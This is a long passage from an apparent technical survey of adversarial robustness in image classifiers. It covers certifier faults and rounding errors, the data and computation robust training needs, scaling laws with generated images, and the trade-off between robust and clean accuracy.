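A robustness certifier can give false guarantees if its code is faulty, even when the proof behind it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found several faults in the published GloRo certifier. In one test, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those of the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the certifier began to compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, yet Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

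A second fault caused the program to certify, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal, although the slightest change can break such a tie.

Many programs estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the norm from above, and had a computer check the proof that their program is correct.

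That proof still assumed that the network itself computes with exact numbers. Real networks round after each operation, and rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray tested whether the slack in Lipschitz certificates is large enough to cover these jumps. Three networks with ordinary rounding had false certificates, but those found had radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, an attack found no false certificate for any test picture.

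Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 come in steps of 0.0625, so the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. The network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 test pictures at a radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

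Murray's remedy subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin before certifying. On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3 only slightly, from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.52%.

Rounding error is harder to correct for at lower precision. With 16-bit numbers, Murray's method could not certify any images. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer significant digits, and their certificate formula assumes exact arithmetic. If such a network also runs in bfloat16, its certificates need a separate bound on the rounding error.

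## How much data and computation robustness needs

Hu and colleagues attributed LipNeXt's robust overfitting to the small size of CIFAR-10 and added computer-generated images to counter it. Adversarial training also overfits in this way. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for an ordinary network to label about 95% of new images correctly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on attacked versions of those images. Under attack, it labelled nearly all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. They asked whether a better training method could close this gap or whether 50,000 images are too few.

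### Two clouds of points

The main model has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, in d dimensions. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud, one centred at θ* and the other at −θ*, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vector θ* has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, a single coordinate gives little information about the class, but all of them together identify it.

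Schmidt and colleagues prove that one labelled example (x, y) is enough to build a classifier that, with high probability, misclassifies at most 1% of unaltered inputs. The classifier labels each new input by the sign of its inner product with w = yx. Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to ε requires more examples, unless ε is tiny. About ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor, are enough. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing.

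Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ is 4. A classifier built from one example misclassifies about 0.05% of unaltered inputs. If an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.3, the classifier misclassifies about 48%. Averaging two examples reduces the error rate under attack to about 10%, and averaging four reduces it to 0.3%. A classifier that used θ* would make almost no errors even under attack, so the task has a robust solution.

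The average of n examples still contains noise of size σ/√n in each weight. This noise mostly cancels on an unaltered input, but it adds up under attack, because the attacker lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. When noise dominates the weights, this reduction is about 0.8εdσ/√n, while the part of the score that indicates the correct class is about d. The classifier is therefore correct under attack only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ², and σ² can grow in proportion to √d.

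### Why a better algorithm would not help

The lower bound applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ* at random from a standard Gaussian and reason as follows:

1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ* is some vector z. As far as anyone can tell from the data, a new input of class 1 comes from a Gaussian cloud around z, and one of class −1 comes from an equally wide cloud around −z.
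2. The attacker subtracts z from every input of class 1 and adds z to every input of class −1.
3. Both clouds now have their centre at zero, so the altered inputs contain no information about the class, and every classifier is wrong half the time on average.
4. The attack stays within the limit if no entry of z is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d entries is about √(2 ln d) times that. With few examples and a large σ, even the largest entry is small enough.

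In this model, the perturbation depends on the training examples but not on the classifier, so the same change fools every classifier trained on those examples. Adversarial examples therefore transfer even between classifiers with different designs.

The bound describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, but it rules out little at the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. With d = 3,072 and σ = 4, the largest entry of z after one example is about 0.9, three times the attacker's limit of 0.3, so the proof does not exclude learning from a single example. Photographs are also distributed nothing like two round clouds. The model shows that clean and robust accuracy can require different amounts of data, but it gives no estimate of how many photographs a network needs.

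### When a threshold is enough

The amount of data needed also depends on the form of the inputs. In a second model, every coordinate is either 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. As in the first model, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more for robust accuracy.

With a simple nonlinear step, one example is enough for robust accuracy too. The classifier first rounds every value to 1 or −1, whichever is closer, which undoes any change smaller than 1. If an attacker lowers a value from 1 to 0.4, rounding restores it to 1.

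MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried putting a fixed thresholding layer at the front of the network. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. With input changes limited to 0.1, it came close to the best published results of the time even with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, where colours take many intermediate values, the same layer made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that thresholding explains why many MNIST defences succeed, which is a good reason not to expect them to work on photographs.

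### A task that needs exponentially many examples

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task with a much larger gap. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are randomly 1 or −1. An arbitrary table assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

An ordinary classifier can read the label from the sign of the last coordinate without error. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table that maps the other coordinates to the label. Because the table is arbitrary, the classifier cannot infer the labels of combinations missing from its training examples. With 27 coordinates, the table has about 67 million entries. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of them, so average robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.8%.

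Real images are not arbitrary tables, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same situation in CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them:

- Components 513 to 3,072 contain only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network that saw nothing else scored about 85% on test pictures.
- The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance. A 1-Lipschitz network could fit them robustly, with 97% certified accuracy on the training pictures, but an ordinary network reached only about 43% on test pictures.
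- With both groups and nothing in between, ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy and robust training 35%.

These results support the account of Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns, without depending on its loose definition of a feature. They also suggest why robust training needs more data. A robust network cannot use the faint directions that make clean classification easy, and the strong directions generalise poorly from 50,000 examples.

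### What happens when the training set grows

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a house-number dataset with over 600,000 training images. On all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Prach and Lampert measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. When they reduced the CIFAR-10 training set, they increased the number of passes through it by the same factor to keep computation equal across networks. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified accuracy. This rise cannot continue forever, and on MNIST certified accuracy levelled off as it approached 100%. Training longer on the same images also helped, but much less.

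They also checked whether their 1-Lipschitz networks were too limited. Trained for 3,000 passes without augmentation, one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, even at a radius of 1. Test accuracy was far lower at every radius. The networks could fit the training pictures robustly but did not generalise from them. A much larger training set might still require a larger network.

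### Unlabelled and generated images

Extra training pictures are easier to find if nobody has to label them. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. An ordinary classifier labelled them, and robust training then used them along with CIFAR-10. This works because ordinary networks already label unattacked pictures well. On SVHN, replacing the true labels of the extra pictures with a classifier's guesses did little harm. The robust training step was essential, since ordinary training on the same 500,000 pictures left accuracy under attack at about zero.

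Later teams replaced found pictures with generated ones, mostly from diffusion models. RobustBench gives these CIFAR-10 results at the usual limit of 8/255:

| Year | Additional training images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | None | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |
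| 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 20 million from a better generator | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% |
| 2023 | 50 million from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

The 2021 results are by Gowal and colleagues, the 2023 results by Wang, Pang and colleagues, and the 2024 result, the highest in the table, by Bartoldson and colleagues. Data accounts for only part of the rise from 59.53% to 73.71%, because the networks grew too. With the same network, WideResNet-28-10, the gain from 2019 to 2023 was 7.8 points. In 2021, the larger network alone added 2.7 points.

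The WideResNet-70-16 rows better isolate the effect of data. Additional images raised that network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to as much as 70.69%, although training recipes also improved between 2020 and 2023. The better image generator used in 2023 also produced higher robust accuracy with 50 million images than its predecessor had with 100 million.

### Why generated images help

Generated images help even though the generators for these CIFAR-10 results learned from the same 50,000 pictures and can't add information about cats or trucks that those pictures lack. The generators can still produce millions of plausible variations, which a network can't memorise as easily as 50,000 pictures.

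Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), varied the share of generated images without changing the length of training. Under a 40-step PGD attack, their transformer scored 56.85% with only real images, 71.29% with half of each, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with only generated images. Training therefore hardly needs real images once the generator has learned from them. Generated images may help other networks less, since transformers overfit small datasets easily.

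Researchers disagree about how much image quality matters. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that it is the main reason generated images help. They found that a network trained with generated images needs fewer principal components of its internal representation to classify well, 11 instead of 14. They also note earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Generated images might therefore help partly because they are cleaner examples of their classes. However, the difference is small and comes from a single pair of networks.

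### A formula for size, data and quality

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how the quality of generated training images affects robustness. The researchers trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images generated with seven different settings. They scored each setting by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means the statistics match exactly, and the seven settings ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

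They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and q for the FID, it can be written as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + q)ˢ/Dᵇ + E(1 + q)ᵗ,

where the other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third is a floor that remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Worse images raise the floor and also change how much each additional image helps. The loss is that of TRADES, so it combines clean and attacked performance.

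The estimated floor is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, which is close to the best available. The same formula gives a floor of roughly 0.7 at an FID of 14, so a mediocre generator limits robustness however many images it produces. The formula predicted results well for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It did not work well for the worst images, with an FID of 35.54, and they needed a more complicated formula to include those.

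The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With good images, both should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% instead of 70.69%. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is often worthwhile because a smaller network takes less computation to run.

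### What one training step costs

Bartoldson and colleagues use ten attack steps and measure computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of classifying a picture once. An ordinary training step equals three forward passes of work, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, because the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the internal values.

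| Part of an adversarial training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean output, for comparison during the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each one forward pass and one backward pass to the image only | 20 |
| Clean and attacked outputs for the TRADES loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both outputs | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An adversarial training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. For the networks studied, full training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. With 300 million parameters and 500 million images, that is about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

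Their best network was of roughly this scale. It trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and the generated images came from a set of 300 million. Training it to classify 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes took over 10²¹ operations, a few per cent of what Meta used to train its first 7-billion-parameter Llama language model.

### The predicted ceiling

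The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% result.

The estimate assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same, and it extends a fitted curve far beyond any experiment. The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second, simpler curve, a power law without a floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the main formula's floor of 0.56. The training runs alone therefore do not establish whether a ceiling exists or where it lies.

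### Attacked images that people mislabel

A small experiment with people provides independent evidence for a ceiling. AutoAttack had made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions of these pictures, and the people also labelled the originals.

The people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling from the formula. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

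Some of these errors have nothing to do with the attack, because the labellers also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counted an attacked picture as invalid unless two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By this test, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the full test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned, for example, a horse into a fairly convincing picture of another animal. The rest showed no clear object.

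Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. These adjusted figures are rough because they rely on three labellers from the research team, but the labels are enough to show that changes within the 8/255 limit sometimes alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. A perfect score on the standard test is therefore not a sensible goal.

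Whether an attack produces an invalid picture, one that no longer fits its label, also depends on the network. An attacker can fool a fragile network with a faint, meaningless change, but has to alter shapes that people notice too in order to fool a robust one. As networks become more robust, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be on invalid pictures.

### Better results with other methods

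Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack, which is higher than the leaderboard's top result, though one of their tables gives 74.94%. They used a vision transformer with 302 million parameters and the 50 million generated images from 2023. Their network saw about as many training samples as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but the samples came from a sixth as many different images, which were of slightly lower quality. The choice of network therefore matters as well as the data.

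Transformers had done poorly on this test before, and Wu and colleagues attribute their transformer's success to generated images and long training. It scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and reached its final figure after 10,000. The optimiser also mattered. A smaller transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, but 94.35% with a newer optimiser called Lion.

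Huang and colleagues also use the internal representations that the diffusion model computes while removing noise from a picture, which contain useful information about the picture's content. During adversarial training, they add a term to the loss that rewards the classifier when its representation of an attacked picture, after a small trainable conversion, points in the same direction as the diffusion model's representation of the original. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so predictions need no extra computation.

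| Data set and network | Generated images | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

All these figures are accuracies under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the gain is largest without generated images, which suggests that the images and the representations provide some of the same information. On ImageNet, generated images reduce the gain only slightly for ConvNeXt-B, from 2.37 to 2.08 points, but halve it for a vision transformer, from 1.33 to 0.65 points. To check that the benefit came from learning to generate images, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to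 classify noisy images. With 1 million generated images, this change lowered robust accuracy from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the result without any such term.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

ImageNet classifiers can train on real photographs from the web. In 2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, presented AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on over a billion such photographs. It saves computation by training in two stages. The first and much longer stage uses pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or less and attacks of one or two steps. The second uses full-sized pictures and three-step attacks. In a test on ImageNet alone, shrinking the pictures in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%.

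Web pictures have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text half of a CLIP-style model, which turns each caption into a list of numbers. This half stays fixed while the image network is trained to give an attacked picture a list close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The model then classifies a picture by comparing its list with those of the class names.

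The largest network, with about a billion parameters, kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network. It also kept 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2, although its training used only ℓ∞ attacks.

Smaller experiments separate the effects of data and network size. With the number of samples processed during training held fixed, adding the 13 million pictures of a larger ImageNet collection to the usual 1.28 million raised accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 56.1%. Switching to a larger network added only 0.2 points when training on the usual pictures, but 2.2 points when training for longer on the larger collection. A large network therefore does little for robustness without enough data, as Bartoldson and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10.

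Training the billion-parameter network took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, 12 times as many as the previous best network. Without the two-stage schedule, it would have taken about 20 times more. The actual total is about half that for the best CIFAR-10 network, though the two teams may count operations differently.

### Domains without a good image generator

Many domains, such as medical scans or malware files, have neither a billion captioned examples nor a generator as good as those for CIFAR-10. A sensible first step is to train robust networks on a quarter, a half and all of the available data, as Prach and Lampert did, and measure how much each doubling improves robustness. If robustness is still rising steeply, collecting more examples is probably a better use of effort than building a larger network.

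Real unlabelled examples are the best-tested substitute for generated ones. Using them requires a classifier that is already accurate on clean inputs, and the examples must come from a source similar to that of the labelled data. On RobustBench, self-training a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures reached 59.53% robust accuracy, while a method from the same year that pre-trained the same architecture on other images reached 54.92%. Where examples come with text, such as a radiologist's report, AdvXL's use of captions may be worth trying, although its results come from web photographs at a far larger scale.

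A mediocre generator may still be useful, but its images can be misleading if they leave out rare cases or blur the differences between classes. FID is a poor guide outside ordinary photographs because it relies on a network trained on them. A more direct check is to vary the share of generated examples in the training set, as Wu and colleagues did, and measure robust accuracy on real examples that were not used to train the generator or the classifier.

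Without additional data, early stopping and CutMix with weight averaging are still useful for images. Knowledge of the inputs can also replace some data, but only if it matches what the attacker can do. For example, MNIST pixels are nearly binary, so thresholding them removes small changes. Thresholding would not have stopped the attacks on PDF files by Biggio and colleagues, who added whole keywords.

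## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Robust training needs more data and computation than ordinary training, and it usually also produces a network that is less accurate on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a typical CIFAR-10 example, in which adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The robust network therefore makes more than two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable for robust classifiers or results from current training methods.

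### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which robustness necessarily reduces ordinary accuracy. Each input belongs to class y = 1 or y = −1. Its first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

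Suppose p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1 in class 1 and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can lower the first feature from 1 to 0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged. But the attacker can also move the average of the weak features from about 0.1 to about −0.1, which is typical of the other class.

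| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.95% | at most 0.6% |

No cleverer classifier can escape this. After the attack, an input of class 1 whose first feature is 1 has weak features that look exactly like those of class −1. An unaltered input of class −1 whose first feature happens to be wrong looks the same. A classifier cannot tell the two apart, so whatever helps it on one hurts it on the other. The attacked kind is 19 times as common, because the first feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore costs at least 19 points of robust accuracy. In general,

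robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy).

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. These limits come from the data distribution, so more training data would not raise them.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds the 95% solution here. Each weak feature adds 0.1 times its weight to the average margin, while the attack subtracts 0.2 times its weight, so the best weight is zero. Similarly, when they adversarially trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 5s from 7s, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier.

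On CIFAR-10, the cost grew with the perturbation limit. Tsipras and colleagues trained one ResNet design at several ℓ∞ limits, and also tried batches that were half unaltered and half attacked:

| Limit | Attacked images only: clean | Attacked images only: robust | Half and half: clean | Half and half: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
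| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

At 8/255, training on mixed batches recovered about five points of clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. Mixing therefore changes the balance between clean and robust accuracy but does not remove the trade-off.

### Whether images fit the example

The example assumes that many weak features predict the class and that an attacker can reverse them. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that photographs contain such features. The example also assumes that the reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time, however much the classifier has learned. If that feature were always right (p = 1), it alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy.

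That assumption is harder to defend for photographs, because people recognise most of them easily, even after small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for the overlap between classes that an unavoidable cost would require. For each image, they found the nearest image of a different class, measured by the ℓ∞ norm:

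| Data set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. The figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two sets. In every case, the classes are more than 2ε apart.

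This separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists for these images. One such classifier picks the class nearest to the image. On CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are 54 brightness steps apart. If an attacker changes one of them by 8 steps, it is at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification.

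The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 900 weak features, two random inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair from different classes would be about 3.2 apart, or 16 times the attacker's limit of 0.2. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfectly accurate and robust on it, but no classifier can be both on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove anything about the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

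Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates this with two separated groups of points on a plane. Many straight lines classify both groups accurately. If the gap is barely wide enough for a robust line, only one of them is robust, and a learner can find it only from examples near the gap's edges.

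Yang and colleagues' training results also point to a problem with generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly, but only 83.51% of unaltered test images. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. An ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images was only about six points lower in testing than in training. The 1-Lipschitz networks of Prach and Lampert had the same problem with generalisation.

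Dropout narrowed the gap somewhat. With TRADES at β = 3, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.55% to 86.43% and accuracy under PGD from 46.63% to 49.01%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a TRADES network with dropout reached 94.10% clean accuracy, compared with 96.66% for an ordinary network with dropout. Better regularisation can therefore improve both measures, but on CIFAR-10 most of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

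### How limited data can cause the loss

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that training on altered inputs can reduce accuracy even if every label is correct and a perfect solution exists. They prove this for linear regression, where the learner predicts a number using the smallest weights that fit all the training examples.

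Suppose each input has three values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the correct answer is always x₁. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 0. The smallest weights that fit it are all zero, so the average squared error on new inputs equals the average of x₁². If we add the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the prediction is wrong by half the difference between x₁ and x₂.

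If the values are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂, the error rises from 1 to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. The extra example was correct, but there was too little data to determine which value mattered, so the learner gave weight to an irrelevant one that varies a lot. Enough varied examples would remove both the ambiguity and the error.

If this account is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data were scarce and hurt it when data were plentiful, an effect they saw mainly on MNIST. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and others proved in 2020 that both trends can occur in one task, where for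 small perturbations the gap can first widen and then close as data increase.

One way to supply the missing data is robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels the extra images. In linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this never increases the clean error. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

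| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 4.5 points, to 91.8%. Ordinary training also improved, to 96.4%, so the gap between the two fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Limited data explain a good part of the loss, but this experiment does not show whether even more data would remove the rest.

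### Whether the definition is at fault

In Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, the blame falls on the loss that adversarial training minimises. Write p(x) for the true class probabilities at an input, q(x) for the network's, and D for a measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. The usual robust loss is the average of

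the maximum of D(p(x), q(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x.

It asks the network to give the same probabilities everywhere around x. Suppose that an image is a cat with probability 0.9, and that a slightly blurrier version nearby is a cat with probability 0.6. A network that reports 0.6 for the blurrier version is right, but the usual loss penalises it for not reporting 0.9. Pang and colleagues propose a self-consistent robust error, SCORE, which compares the network with the truth at the same point:

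the maximum of D(p(x′), q(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x.

A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′ for photographs, so SCORE cannot be computed directly. But if D satisfies the triangle inequality, SCORE is at most the usual loss plus a constant that does not depend on the network. Pang and colleagues therefore keep the usual procedure and replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the squared difference between probabilities.

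This change, together with a cap on the loss, raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.61%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 61%. Most of this larger gain seems to come from a weaker robustness penalty (lower β). With the squared difference, clean accuracy was 86.64% at β = 6 and 88.60% at β = 3.

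SCORE removes the conflict partly by changing what counts as robust. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that reports the true probabilities is the most accurate combination in the first table, with 99.95% clean accuracy and at most 0.6% robust accuracy. It is perfect by SCORE's standard, because an attacked input in that task looks more like the other class. This does not help anyone who needs the classifier to predict the original label under attack. For their tests, Pang and colleagues assume that small perturbations leave the correct label unchanged, so they measure robust accuracy in the usual way. They also accept that limited data still cause a trade-off in practice.

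Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for some data, making a classifier robust necessarily lowers its ordinary accuracy. Nobody has shown that this is true for photographs, and at least part of the drop measured there is avoidable, because extra data and better loss functions have reduced it.

### The cost across 186 robust networks

Papers on robustness usually report a network's clean accuracy without giving the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* made this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. About half of the designs had no published ordinary result, so 94 of the 184 matches are proxies, which use the accuracy of a similar design. The table also gives the result for direct matches alone.

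| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, direct matches | Number of direct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points | 30 |

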